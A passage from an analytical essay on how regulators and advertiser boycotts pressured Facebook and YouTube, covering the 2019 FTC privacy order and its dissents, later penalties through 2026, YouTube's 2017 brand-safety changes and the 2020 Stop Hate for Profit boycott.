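Some of these were substantial. Facebook had found that people were entering phone numbers and email addresses into its search tool to copy public profiles, and Schroepfer thought most users could have had theirs copied this way. The tool was also useful, and accounted for 7 percent of all searches in Bangladesh. In April 2019 the company went further and warned that it might bar apps with little utility, such as personality quizzes (O'Neil, 2019, *API Updates and Important Changes*).

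At least part of the system lasted. In a notice added in October 2025 to *Facebook Platform Changes in Development* (Archibong, 2018), Facebook still directs developers to its app review process. Seven years is a long time for a concession to last, though Facebook could keep the process while relaxing what it approves.

The changes were also peripheral to Facebook's business. They mostly restricted outside developers, whose apps brought in little of its revenue, and Facebook could still collect the same data and use it to target advertisements. Only the end of Partner Categories directly affected advertising, and advertising revenue in the third quarter was still 33 percent higher than a year earlier. Mozilla's demand for stronger default settings was closer to users' own experience of Facebook, but Mozilla was only one advertiser, and its departure could not cost Facebook much.

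It is doubtful how much of this the boycott won. The first six measures came within days of the newspaper reports, before Facebook could have known how many users would leave for good, so fear of losing them may have played a part. But politicians and regulators were also questioning the company. Facebook's *Cracking Down on Platform Abuse* (2018) says that some of the changes were already under way and others were related to the new European law, though the week's events had sped them up. Facebook had reason to play down the pressure, but the law's start date had been known for two years. The end of access to friends' data, which would have done the most to stop Kogan, dates from 2014.

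## Regulators after Cambridge Analytica and the 2019 order against Facebook

Facebook chose the changes it announced in spring 2018 and was free to undo most of them. The FTC went further in July 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay the agency $5 billion and follow a new privacy order for 20 years. The FTC could demand so much mainly because Facebook had signed a consent order in 2012, which the agency said the company had broken.

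### The promise Facebook made in 2012

In 2011 the FTC filed an eight-count complaint accusing Facebook of deceiving its users. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) recounts some of the charges. Facebook had claimed that outside apps would see only the user information they needed to operate, when they could reach nearly all of a user's information. Facebook had also made public some details that users might have marked as private, such as their friend lists.

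Facebook settled while denying liability. The final order, which the FTC (2012) approved that August, required Facebook to get users' express consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings. Facebook also had to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside auditor check the programme every two years. The audits were to continue for 20 years, but Facebook paid no fine, according to Orrick's *FTC Finalizes Privacy Settlement with Facebook* (2012).

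The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties from one that breaks an order. By 2019 the maximum penalty was $42,530 per violation. The 2012 order therefore cost Facebook little when it signed, but made repeating the conduct much more expensive.

According to the complaint that the FTC (2019) announced with the second settlement, Facebook soon repeated its earlier conduct. Four months after the first order became final, it removed a notice from its main privacy page telling users that their friends' apps could receive their data, but it kept sharing the data. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would stop, but the FTC alleged that some apps still had access in June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica reports.

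Chopra cites internal documents showing that Facebook let apps that spent more than a certain amount on its advertising collect excessive data, and cut off apps that spent less. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy practices under the 2012 order while these violations took place.

### What Facebook agreed to in 2019

*Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, by the three commissioners who approved the penalty (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019), puts it at about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23 percent of its profit. The penalty equaled roughly 33 days of revenue. A boycott would have had to keep about 15 percent of Facebook's North American users away for a year to cost the company as much.

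Facebook's share price nevertheless rose when news of the fine leaked, MIT Technology Review reported. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a loss of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the news mostly ended their uncertainty, though critics took the rise as a sign that the fine was too small.

The order itself mainly concerns how Facebook makes and records decisions about privacy. Chopra objected to each of its main parts:

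| Part of the order | What it requires | Chopra's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Board privacy committee | Independent directors receive quarterly briefings on privacy risks | The committee has no specific authority over the privacy programme's design, budget or management |
| Outside assessor | An assessor tests the programme every two years, relying mainly on its own evidence | The order sets no benchmark for an effective programme |
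| Certifications | Mark Zuckerberg and compliance officers certify compliance every quarter and every year | Zuckerberg certifies only that Facebook followed the procedures and that he knows of no material breach |
| Privacy reviews | Facebook documents the risks of each new or changed product before launch | Facebook decides for itself which risks are acceptable |

Some of these parts fix weaknesses in the 2012 order. The assessor may no longer rely primarily on what Facebook's managers say, and the FTC can remove an assessor who does poor work. Zuckerberg controlled most of Facebook's votes, but less than the two-thirds needed to remove committee members for their good-faith work. He personally faces civil and criminal penalties if he signs a false certification.

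The order also bars Facebook from using phone numbers for advertising if users gave them to secure their accounts. When Facebook enforces its rules on app developers, it may not favour those who bring it money. It must encrypt passwords, and it must get users' consent before using facial recognition in ways that go materially beyond what it has told them. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020, so its 20-year term ends in 2040.

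In return, the FTC gave up all claims that Facebook had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including claims about violations it had not discovered. It also gave up other consumer-protection claims it already knew about. The release covered Facebook's officers and directors, including Zuckerberg.

The settlement counts as a standing rule under the four grades used earlier, because it binds Facebook's conduct for 20 years. But most of its requirements are procedural, so Facebook can keep collecting nearly all the data it collected before, as long as it reviews and documents the decision to do so.

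### Why two commissioners voted against it

The vote was 3–2, with the Republicans in favour, according to Common Dreams (2019). The two Democrats, Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, dissented.

Chopra mainly argued that the settlement left Facebook's business model alone. Facebook earned most of its money by predicting which advertisements each user would respond to, and more data made the predictions better. Apps kept people active on the site and passed data back to it, so Facebook had a financial reason to give developers generous access. Chopra thought this incentive had caused the violations and would cause more. "Breaking the law has to be riskier than following it," he wrote in his dissent. He compared the order to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seat belts instead of installing them.

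Chopra tested the order against Facebook's plan to integrate Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram. The order only required Facebook to describe the risks, how it might reduce them, and any consent procedures it had. It did not prohibit the integration or require users' consent to it.

Chopra also objected to the size of the penalty and the treatment of Zuckerberg. The majority gave no estimate of what Facebook had gained from the violations, whereas in 2012 the FTC had made Google pay more than five times its unjust gains. The majority also cited no depositions of Zuckerberg or any other Facebook executive, and without that evidence Chopra saw no basis for releasing the executives from liability. Slaughter wanted to take Facebook to court, and later told Digiday that the case was a good example of the FTC settling because litigation costs too much.

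### Would a court have given more?

Simons and colleagues replied that the dissenters were comparing the settlement with an imaginary alternative. The FTC could get only what it could win in court or negotiate, and they thought a court would have given less. The highest civil penalty from a litigated FTC consumer-protection case was $168 million, against the satellite broadcaster Dish Network. The judge in that case could in theory have imposed more than $727 billion, but the actual penalty was 12 percent of Dish's profits, about half the proportion Facebook paid.

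They also doubted that a judge would create a new board committee, because Facebook's existing board was legal. They considered limits on data collection a matter for Congress.

Limits on data collection were a core demand, and Facebook had good reason to resist them. A limit that cut its revenue by 9 percent would have cost as much in the first year as the one-time $5 billion penalty, and would have kept costing it money for the life of the order. This supports the majority's view that Facebook would not have agreed to such limits, but also Chopra's view that the penalty was too small to change the company's incentives.

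In October 2026 a New Mexico state judge imposed a much larger penalty, ordering Meta, the company called Facebook until 2021, to pay $25 billion for misleading users (Hendricks, 2026, *No corporation is too powerful*). The lawsuit stemmed from Cambridge Analytica, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection* (2026). A jury had counted nearly 43.9 million violations. The judge reduced the penalty to about $570 per violation from the legal maximum of $5,000, which would have totaled $219.5 billion.

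The comparison with the FTC's case is imperfect because the New Mexico judge applied a different law, and the New Mexico case also covered claims about hate speech and misinformation. Meta says it will appeal, and experts cited in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) say it has a strong basis for seeking a reduction. But Meta's own lawyers had proposed a limit of $3.45 billion, more than two-thirds of the FTC's nationwide penalty, for a state with less than 1 percent of the country's population.

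The majority was probably too pessimistic about how much money a court would award, but it was right that litigation would be slow. The New Mexico judgment came more than eight years after the scandal, and the state's attorney general thinks an appeal could take three or four more. The judge has not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wants, so the case has so far imposed a large monetary judgment on Meta but no new rules for its conduct.

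### Other fines, lawsuits and a new law

Several other cases arose from the scandal or from similar complaints about Facebook's handling of data:

| Who brought the case | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner | £500,000 fine | October 2018 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | $100 million penalty | July 2019 |
| Facebook users, in a class action | $725 million settlement | December 2022 |
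| Shareholders, against directors and executives | $190 million settlement | July 2025, amount disclosed that November |
| 46 US states and two territories | $459 million settlement | Summer 2026 |
| New Mexico | $25 billion judgment, which Meta plans to appeal | October 2026 |

The British fine was the maximum under the law in force when the misuse took place, and Facebook earned that much in a few minutes. The SEC, which regulates securities markets, penalised Facebook for telling investors that someone might misuse its data when it already knew that someone had. Excluding the New Mexico case, the company's payments in these cases total about $1.3 billion, roughly a quarter of the FTC penalty.

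The shareholders alleged in their suit that the directors had let Facebook overpay in the FTC settlement so that the agency would not name Zuckerberg as a defendant. They wanted the people they sued to repay the company billions of dollars. The parties settled on the second day of the trial in Delaware, before Zuckerberg testified, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act on 28 June 2018, and the law took effect in January 2020. It lets residents see and delete the data that companies hold on them and refuse its sale. Campaigners were already collecting signatures for a ballot measure on privacy before the scandal broke, and Facebook had given $200,000 to the committee opposing it. The scandal made public opposition awkward for Facebook, which withdrew its support from the committee in April 2018. Legislators then passed the law in a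 hurry so that the campaigners would drop their measure.

### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC voted 3–0 to begin a proceeding to change the order. According to Security Magazine, it alleged that Meta had not fully complied, had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app, and had misrepresented some app developers' access to private data. The proposed changes would stop Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, which would affect its core business more directly than anything in the 2019 settlement.

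The parties have spent most of the time since then arguing about who has the power to change the order. Meta asked Timothy Kelly, the judge who had approved the settlement, to stop the FTC from changing it. Kelly ruled that he had no continuing jurisdiction over the agreement attached to his judgment (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). Meta also argued that the FTC's proceeding was unconstitutional, but in March 2024 two courts refused to halt it on those grounds (Fortune, 2024).

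At a hearing that November, Meta's lawyer argued that the FTC could not modify a consent order without the company's agreement. The 2019 settlement made this dispute harder for the agency, as the transcript, FTC's *Facebook OTSC Hearing/Oral Argument* (2024), shows. Facebook had expressly accepted in the first settlement that the FTC could modify the order later, but the 2019 order has no such clause, and Meta's lawyer maintained that it had completely replaced the first. Several commissioners were sceptical, and the agency rejected Meta's arguments in January 2025, in FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025).

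Four months later an appeals court ruled that Kelly's court did have jurisdiction over the settlement (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit*, 2025). Meta then renewed its attempt to stop the FTC, and the government was still resisting in April 2026 (Yuan and Swift, *US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt to stop reopening of $5bn privacy*, 2026). The restrictions at stake could also prevent Meta from training AI on minors' data. Jurisdiction was still unresolved by mid-November 2026, and Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* describes Meta's lawyer telling a federal judge that only his court could oversee the order.

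In 2019, Chopra listed reopening the 2012 order as one way to limit data collection without first going to a federal court. The delay since 2023 suggests that this route would also have been slow, though Facebook could not have argued in 2019 that it had never agreed to modifications.

### Whether Facebook's data practices changed

The 2019 order changed Facebook's procedures, but there is much less evidence that it changed how much data the company collects or what it does with the data.

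The FTC's 2023 allegations are one sign that problems continued. They drew partly on gaps that the new outside assessor had found in the privacy programme. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The assessor's findings suggest that the 2019 order made problems easier to detect, since the audits under the 2012 order had failed to stop years of violations.

The New Mexico case also casts doubt on Facebook's 2018 promise to notify people whose data an app had misused. The judge found that it had notified users about only two apps out of thousands, Hendricks reports, although apps linked to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. Meta's lawyers called the state's evidence outdated and argued that five years of work had turned up only one other data breach, according to ABC News. But Facebook had promised to report misuse, which can happen without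 a security breach.

### What public anger added

In the formula for R, the cost of refusing, these penalties belong to L, the expected legal costs. If p is the chance that a regulator acts and F is the amount it can then obtain,

$$L = p \times F.$$

The 2012 order raised the penalty (F) that Facebook faced for deceptive conduct. Facebook paid nothing over the deceptions the FTC alleged in 2011, but agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of similar conduct while the order was in force.

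The scandal raised p. Newspapers first reported the Cambridge Analytica misuse in December 2015, when the 2012 order was already in force, but the FTC did not announce an investigation until March 2018, after a much bigger wave of coverage. The public was angrier by then, but the later reports also gave a far larger number of victims and included a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account of the operation from the inside. Trump had also become president, which made the work of his campaign's consultants more newsworthy.

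It is hard to find any separate effect of the boycott. The FTC announced its investigation when #DeleteFacebook was days old, and neither its press release on the settlement nor the majority's statement mentions users leaving. Chopra cites the Pew survey of Facebook users, but uses it to estimate how many people wanted more privacy.

A complaint from one consumer group, Consumer Reports, had a clearer effect. According to Simons and colleagues, the FTC opened an inquiry after news reports and the complaint, and that inquiry led to its allegations about facial recognition and the consent rule that followed. The group had identified a particular setting and given the agency a reason to think it was deceptive.

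New Mexico could seek penalties without a prior order because its law allows up to $5,000 for a first violation, but its case depended on false promises. The judge cited 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, many of them by Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer. Even if a company's reassuring statement changes nothing at the time, a regulator can later use it as evidence of deception.

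## The advertisers' withdrawal from YouTube in 2017

On 17 March 2017 the British government suspended its YouTube advertising because its advertisements were appearing beside hateful videos. Four days later Google, which owns YouTube, announced stricter rules, whereas the FTC took 16 months to settle with Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica reports. More than 250 organisations withdrew their advertising from YouTube, and Google said that most of those that paused had returned by December. Small video makers bore part of the cost of winning them back.

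### How a Mercedes advertisement reached an Isis video

Advertisers once bought space in a particular newspaper or television programme. In programmatic advertising, software buys the chance to show an advertisement to a particular person on whatever page that person opens. According to The Times (2017), the person's internet address and browsing history go to an auction site, where advertising agencies bid almost instantly. Google's DoubleClick ran one of the largest of these sites. A carmaker, for example, pays more to reach someone who has visited car websites. The winner's advertisement appears, and the owner of the page can receive part of the money. Advertisers relied on blacklists to keep their advertisements off extreme pages, but the blacklists often failed.

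On 9 February 2017 the newspaper reported that its journalists had opened such pages and found an advertisement for the new Mercedes E-Class on a video that showed the Isis flag and praised jihad. An advertisement for Marie Curie, a hospice charity, appeared on a video promoting Combat 18, a violent pro-Nazi group. Many of the advertisers did not know that their advertisements were running on such videos.

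Advertisements on these videos generally paid $5 to $8 per 1,000 views or clicks, and the poster kept 55 percent. If that split applied to the whole amount, a video with 100,000 views earned its poster $275 to $440. The sums were small, but posters needed Google's approval to earn them, which made the failure harder to excuse.

The Times had its own interest in the story, since newspapers compete with Google for advertising. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017) expected Europe's "hostile industry of media owners" to be happy to publicise further failings. But Google did not dispute the findings, and it took some of the videos down.

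### Who left, and for how long

Few advertisers left at first. Thomson Reuters suspended some of its automated advertising within a week, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters halts digital ads after 'funding terrorism' report* (2017). The larger withdrawal began five weeks after the first article, when The Times reported that public-sector advertisements were running beside homophobic and antisemitic videos. The government, Sainsbury's, Argos and the Guardian pulled out, Fortune (2017) reported.

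Marks & Spencer and HSBC had joined them by 20 March, and AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson by 22 March (CNN, 2017). Walmart, PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and Starbucks had also withdrawn by 27 March (SiliconANGLE, *Advertiser exodus from YouTube catches fire as Google stands to lose millions*, 2017). The figure of more than 250 organisations in Telecompaper's *AT&T, Verizon lead US advertisers abandoning YouTube* covers only those that stopped advertising in Britain. Advertisers mostly kept buying space beside Google's search results, the source of most of Google's revenue.

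Procter & Gamble, the biggest advertiser in the United States, did not advertise on YouTube from March 2017 to April 2018. It had advertised on about 3 million channels before the boycott, but on its return it would use fewer than 10,000, and only videos it had reviewed itself (Star Tribune, *P&G ends its YouTube advertising boycott, but with a catch*, 2018).

Most other advertisers returned sooner. A Google executive gave the December 2017 estimate at a conference, according to Axios (2017). The data firm MediaRadar found that 82 percent of YouTube's 50 biggest advertisers in early 2017 were spending there again in early 2018, as reported in Business Insider's *'They're racing to forgive and jump back in'* (2018). AT&T had not returned. The 82 percent includes any company that spent anything, even if it spent only a tenth of its old budget.

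### The revenue at risk

The brokerage Nomura Instinet thought the boycott could cut YouTube's 2017 revenue by up to 7.5 percent, or about $750 million (Ingram, 2017, *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million*). Five of the top 20 American advertisers had frozen their spending with Google (Rath, 2017, *Analysts Predict the YouTube Advertiser Boycott Will Cost Google $750 Million*). RBC Capital Markets was much less worried, and calculated that even a 10 percent fall in revenue from YouTube and from the advertisements Google places on other websites would lower Google's total revenue by only 1.7 percent (Silicon Republic, *YouTube advertising mess could cost company $750m*).

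Google's parent company, Alphabet (2017), reported advertising revenue of $22.7 billion for the second quarter, the first full quarter after the withdrawals. That was 18 percent more than a year earlier. This growth is consistent with Nomura's estimate, because a loss of $750 million spread over a year comes to about $190 million a quarter, which would have lowered the growth rate by only one percentage point. On Alphabet's April 2017 earnings call, an analyst asked whether advertisers' budgets for YouTube had changed materially. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave no figure and said that conversations with advertisers were very positive.

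Alphabet first published YouTube's advertising revenue with its results for 2019. Revenue was $8.15 billion in 2017, $11.16 billion in 2018 and $15.15 billion in 2019. Nomura had used an estimate of $10.2 billion for 2017, but that was a guess at a number Alphabet kept private, so the $2 billion gap does not measure the boycott's effect. Without a figure for 2016, outsiders cannot tell whether growth slowed in 2017. Revenue grew 37 percent in 2018, so the boycott probably did no lasting damage.

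### What YouTube changed

Google's first response was defensive. On the day the government left, Harris (2017), in *Improving our brand safety controls*, wrote for Google UK that its policies worked as intended in the vast majority of cases. Google's head of Europe apologised on 20 March, and the next day Schindler (2017), in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, apologised again and listed specific changes. Others followed over the next year:

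| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Google removes advertising from more content that attacks people over race, religion or gender |
| March 2017 | By default, advertisements avoid "potentially objectionable" content, and Google promises simpler tools for excluding channels |
| April 2017 | A channel needs 10,000 lifetime views before it can carry advertisements |
| December 2017 | Google aims to have more than 10,000 people working on content that may break its rules |
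| January 2018 | A channel needs 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year |
| January 2018 | Google promises human review of every video in Google Preferred, its premium package, and reports from outside firms on where advertisements run |

YouTube (2017) explained that the minimum of 10,000 views gave it enough information to judge whether a channel was following the rules. Nine months later, having found that information insufficient, it raised the threshold and applied the new one to existing channels from 20 February 2018. Unlike these standing rules, the reviews and reports were procedural changes, but advertisers could use them. *YouTube doubles down on brand safety, promising greater transparency for advertisers* (Shields, 2018) describes a three-tier system that let each advertiser choose how cautious to be, and reports that the verification firm Integral Ad Science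 was testing the first outside reports.

Human review covered only a small part of the site. In April 2018 a Google executive called the review "99% effective", according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Exec Says Three-Month-Old Brand Safety Measures Have Been “99% Effective”* (2018), but the claim was about Google Preferred, which contained the top 5 percent of YouTube's content. That same month CNN found ads from more than 300 advertisers on videos that endorsed white supremacy, paedophilia and other extreme positions, the Star Tribune reported. Procter & Gamble still returned to YouTube, because it no longer relied on the platform to choose which videos its ads ran on.

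Outside verification has lasted, and in June 2026 Integral Ad Science extended its checks to YouTube's audio advertisements, according to the firm's *IAS Expands Brand Safety & Suitability Measurement to YouTube Audio Ads Campaigns* (2026). Critics dispute the value of these checks. An advertising executive quoted by AdExchanger accused the verification firms of incompetence or deliberate fraud, and another critic said clients paid them mainly to have someone else to blame.

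### Why Google gave way so quickly

The advertisers asked for something Google also wanted. Advertising space that might embarrass the buyer is harder to sell, so better controls made YouTube's product more valuable. Google had to pay reviewers and give up advertising on some videos, but it could expect to recover part of that cost from reassured advertisers. Although the demand concerned Google's main source of income, it was not a core demand, because Google could meet it and still sell targeted advertising as before.

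The advertisers' demand was also specific. The prime minister's spokesman wanted assurance that Google had the technical expertise to keep government advertisements out of "the wrong places", and AT&T said it would advertise only on Google's search until Google could ensure the problem would not recur. Google could satisfy each advertiser separately, and each could examine reports on where its advertisements had run. These checks were imperfect, as CNN's findings showed, but a Facebook user in 2018 had no comparable way to see where their data had gone.

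An advertiser that left YouTube immediately stopped its advertisements from appearing beside extremist videos, even if every competitor stayed. Nobody had to organise the withdrawal, so it was only loosely a pressure campaign. Campaigners cannot count on the same response when their demands do little for advertisers, as with much of what the 2020 boycott of Facebook sought.

The advertisers could also spend their money elsewhere. American television networks were about to sell long-term advertising contracts, and Nomura thought some of YouTube's customers might move their budgets there. But advertisers who stayed away from YouTube risked missing the large numbers of young people who watched online video. An executive at the advertising agency Mediassociates told Business Insider that brands had felt conflicted about leaving and were now rushing back. Google could reasonably expect most of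 them to return once it had made a credible effort.

### What creators lost

When YouTube (2018) announced the higher threshold, it said that 99 percent of the affected channels had earned less than $100 in the past year and 90 percent had earned less than $2.50 in the past month. It did not say how many channels were affected. The rule also cost YouTube little. If YouTube kept 45 percent of advertising revenue, it earned about $82 from a channel that earned its owner $100, and advertisers could move some of their spending to other videos. Meanwhile, the number of channels earning six figures had grown by more than 40 percent in a year.

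YouTube now treated channels very differently depending on their size and popularity. The most popular could qualify for human review and a place in the premium package. Ordinary channels depended largely on automated judgments, and the smallest could not earn advertising money at all. Small channels were restricted because they were expensive to check, although a small audience does not make a video harmful, and YouTube acknowledged that one large channel could also damage its standing with advertisers. Procter & Gamble's new policy was harsher. It cut off more than 99 percent of the channels the company had used, whatever they had posted.

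Some creators also risked losing income for covering lawful but sensitive subjects. The new default steered advertisements away from "potentially objectionable" content that YouTube's rules allowed, unless an advertiser chose otherwise. A report about terrorism can share words and images with terrorist propaganda, and software may not tell them apart. Automated systems had already made the opposite mistake, placing advertisements beside unsuitable material. The Times recalled an advertisement for the Royal Ascot horse races on a site about sex with animals, apparently because the site used the word "horse" so often. Tubefilter's *Facing $750 Million Ad Boycott, YouTube Implements Broader Demonetization Policies* (2017) reported the wider removal of advertising within a week of Google's announcement, but YouTube did not publish how many lawful videos it affected.

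### Whether the harmful videos went away

A video that loses its advertising stays online, and the advertisers had mostly asked only that their ads not run with it. Losing a few hundred dollars in ad revenue would not deter someone who posts propaganda to win recruits.

Wojcicki's *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform* reports that YouTube removed more than 150,000 videos for violent extremism between June and December 2017, and that by the end of that period it was removing nearly 70 percent of such material within eight hours of upload. These figures suggest that extremist videos had less time to find an audience. They do not show how many remained, since users were uploading 400 hours of video every minute and a higher count of removals can reflect better detection or more uploads. The removals may also not have been due to advertisers. British MPs had criticised YouTube over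 extremist content in August 2016, before any advertiser left, and Google had to answer to the government, which was a possible regulator as well as a customer.

Advertisers left YouTube for a second time in late 2017 over inappropriate videos of children, and Google then set its goal of 10,000 reviewers (Axios, *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018*, 2017). YouTube also began closing the comments on some videos. In February 2019 Nestlé and Disney suspended their advertising after reports that paedophiles were exploiting videos on the site and using the comments sections, according to a press summary by the Home Office (2019), Britain's interior ministry. Rules that judge a channel by its size or a video by its content work poorly against this problem, because strangers can leave predatory comments under an innocent family video. The 2019 withdrawal had no visible effect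 on YouTube's advertising revenue, which grew 36 percent that year.

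## The 2020 advertiser boycott of Facebook and why it won less

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook, about four times as many as had left YouTube in 2017. Civil rights groups organised the boycott, called Stop Hate for Profit, to make Facebook act against hate speech and misinformation. Facebook's revenue still grew that quarter. The company changed some of its rules in 2020 but refused the broader demand to answer to the groups that hate speech harms. In 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful conduct.

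### From Trump's posts to the July pause

On 25 May 2020 Minneapolis police murdered George Floyd, and Black Lives Matter protests spread across the United States. Donald Trump, then president, posted inflammatory statements that many people read as support for violence against the protesters. Facebook treated the posts more leniently than other platforms did, and journalists later revealed that Mark Zuckerberg had phoned Trump to discuss them.

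The organisers included the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Color of Change and the National Hispanic Media Coalition. Sleeping Giants, an online group known for persuading advertisers to abandon the right-wing site Breitbart, also took part. According to *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago* (Abril, 2020), the organisers had already tried talking to Facebook and decided that threatening its income might work better. They asked companies to suspend their Facebook advertising for July and published nine demands on accountability, decency and support for victims of harassment.

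The fullest account of the campaign is *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025), by a media researcher at the University of Leicester. It draws on more than 100 documents and eight interviews with people from three companies that had joined, one of the organising groups, two activist organisations and two advertising associations. Hill interviewed no one from Facebook, so the account of the company's reasoning depends on its public statements. The interviews also ended in August 2020, before some of the main rule changes.

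Many companies joined because their own staff pressed them to, especially if they had been slow to respond to the protests in May. Others had spent years advertising their social responsibility and feared that silence would look like indifference. A small agency told Hill that the boycott was "something doable". Procter & Gamble, which had stayed off YouTube for a year, did not join. Unilever stopped advertising on Facebook for the rest of 2020, but separately from the campaign.

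At its height the boycott had 1,100 participants, including 200 large corporations. Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers (Hsu and Lutz, 2020, *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?*), so about one in 8,000 took part publicly. Others cut their spending without announcing it.

### What Facebook lost in July

The number of participants matters less than how much they spent. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, told investors that the top 100 advertisers supplied less than 20 percent of revenue. The data firm Pathmatics estimated that the top 100 spent $221.4 million in the first 29 days of July 2020, which was 12 percent less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. If they supplied the full 20 percent, and Facebook was earning $86 billion a year (four times its revenue for that quarter), the boycott cost it about

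$$s \times V \times t = (0.20 \times 0.12) \times \$86\text{ billion} \times \tfrac{1}{12} \approx \$170\text{ million}.$$

Other figures give lower and higher answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Revenue lost | Share of third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the top 100's spending, as Pathmatics measured it | $30 million | 0.1% |
| A 12% cut for one month by advertisers who supply 20% of revenue | $170 million | 0.8% |
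| 200 large corporations, worth $7 billion a year, spend nothing for one month | $580 million | 2.7% |

The lowest figure is probably too low. Pathmatics' total for the top 100 advertisers is only about 3 percent of what Facebook earned in those 29 days, far below the share Sandberg's remark suggests, so the firm may have seen only part of their spending. The highest figure assumes that the $7 billion Hill cites is a yearly amount and that all 200 corporations stopped completely. None of the three figures accounts for how much more the top advertisers might have spent without the boycott, or for how much the pandemic would have cut their budgets anyway.

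Facebook also recovered some of this money from other advertisers. It sells advertising space by auction, so when one bidder leaves, another can take the space at a slightly lower price. If a boycotting company would have paid $10 for a thousand views and the next bidder pays $9, Facebook loses only $1. eMarketer's *Despite media attention, this summer’s Facebook ad boycott* (2020) suggests that the withdrawals probably made room for new or smaller advertisers. North American ad spending on Facebook and Instagram fell by 31.6 percent in the first week of July, according to the marketing platform Socialbakers, but spending for the whole third quarter was 61.7 percent higher than in the second.

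Facebook's revenue for July to September rose 22 percent from a year earlier to $21.5 billion. The increase of about $3.9 billion was nearly seven times the highest estimate in the table. A Facebook finance executive credited small and medium-sized businesses, many of which had moved their sales online during the pandemic and were buying more advertising there. Even a very large advertiser could do little by itself. Microsoft had been Facebook's third-largest advertiser in 2019, but Pathmatics estimated that Microsoft spent $5.1 million a month in the spring of 2020, less than a tenth of 1 percent of Facebook's monthly revenue.

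Some advertisers also paused their spending on Twitter, a much smaller company, which suffered more for a short time. Its advertising revenue for the last three weeks of June was 15 percent lower than a year before, but rose strongly in the third quarter.

Most participants soon returned to Facebook. About a quarter of the Facebook advertisers who used the agency Tinuiti paused their ads for all of July, and roughly three-quarters of those were back in August. Returning posed little risk to their reputations. Only three in ten Americans told Morning Consult that joining the boycott would improve their view of a company, and an agency executive told eMarketer that brands that kept advertising escaped the backlash they had expected.

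Abril found that Verizon, Clorox, Coca-Cola, HP and Lego were still boycotting Facebook in November, and that Target and Netflix had cut their monthly spending by more than three-quarters. Lego, however, was still buying advertisements on Instagram, which Facebook owns.

### Which demands Facebook met

Facebook's response varied from one demand to the next:

| What campaigners wanted | What Facebook did | Result |
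|---|---|---|
| A senior civil rights post | Created one | Granted |
| Independent audits | Promised an audit | Partly granted |
| A ban on Holocaust denial | Banned posts that deny or distort the Holocaust | Granted |
| Action on politicians' harmful posts | Introduced warning labels, which leave the post online | Partly granted |
| Removal of extremist groups | Removed some, including groups in the Boogaloo movement | Partly granted |
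| Protection from harassment | Removed content that encouraged people to harass others | Partly granted |
| Accountability to the groups that hate speech harms | Continued to consult civil rights leaders but kept the decisions for itself | Refused |

The Holocaust denial ban was the clearest gain, because it was a standing rule. The civil rights role was a procedural change, and its value depended on how much authority it carried. The labels were also a standing rule, but a weak one for campaigners who wanted the posts removed.

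In their closing statement, the organisers claimed to have "forced an unprecedented public examination" of the harm Facebook did to marginalised communities. They listed the civil rights role, the promised audit, a new team to study bias in algorithms and the removal of the Boogaloo groups as results. They also included the publication of an unflattering civil rights audit, but Facebook had commissioned that audit in 2018, so the boycott can at most have drawn attention to it.

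Zuckerberg told staff that the boycott's threat to "a small percent of our revenue" would not change Facebook's approach, and that the advertisers would be back "soon enough". The advertisers did come back, but he also had a reason to sound firm. If advertisers believed that a one-month pause had changed Facebook's rules, they or other campaigners could try another.

The timing doesn't fully fit either account. Facebook announced the labels on 26 June, after companies had begun to join the boycott but before the July pause, so it may have been trying to limit the boycott. It banned Holocaust denial in the autumn, after most of the advertisers had returned. By then a presidential election was also approaching, and civil rights groups had been criticizing Facebook for months. Hill concludes that the boycott was largely symbolic but added to the public criticism that led to the changes. This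 conclusion is reasonable and matches King's finding that boycotts work mainly through reputation. Hsu and Lutz also thought the boycott might have hurt Facebook's reputation more than its profits.

### How an industry alliance helped Facebook refuse

Facebook could also point to a different set of promises it had made to advertisers. In 2019, after a gunman used Facebook to livestream his attack on mosques in Christchurch, advertisers in New Zealand boycotted the platform and asked the World Federation of Advertisers, their international trade body, to act. The federation set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which brought large advertisers and agencies together with Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

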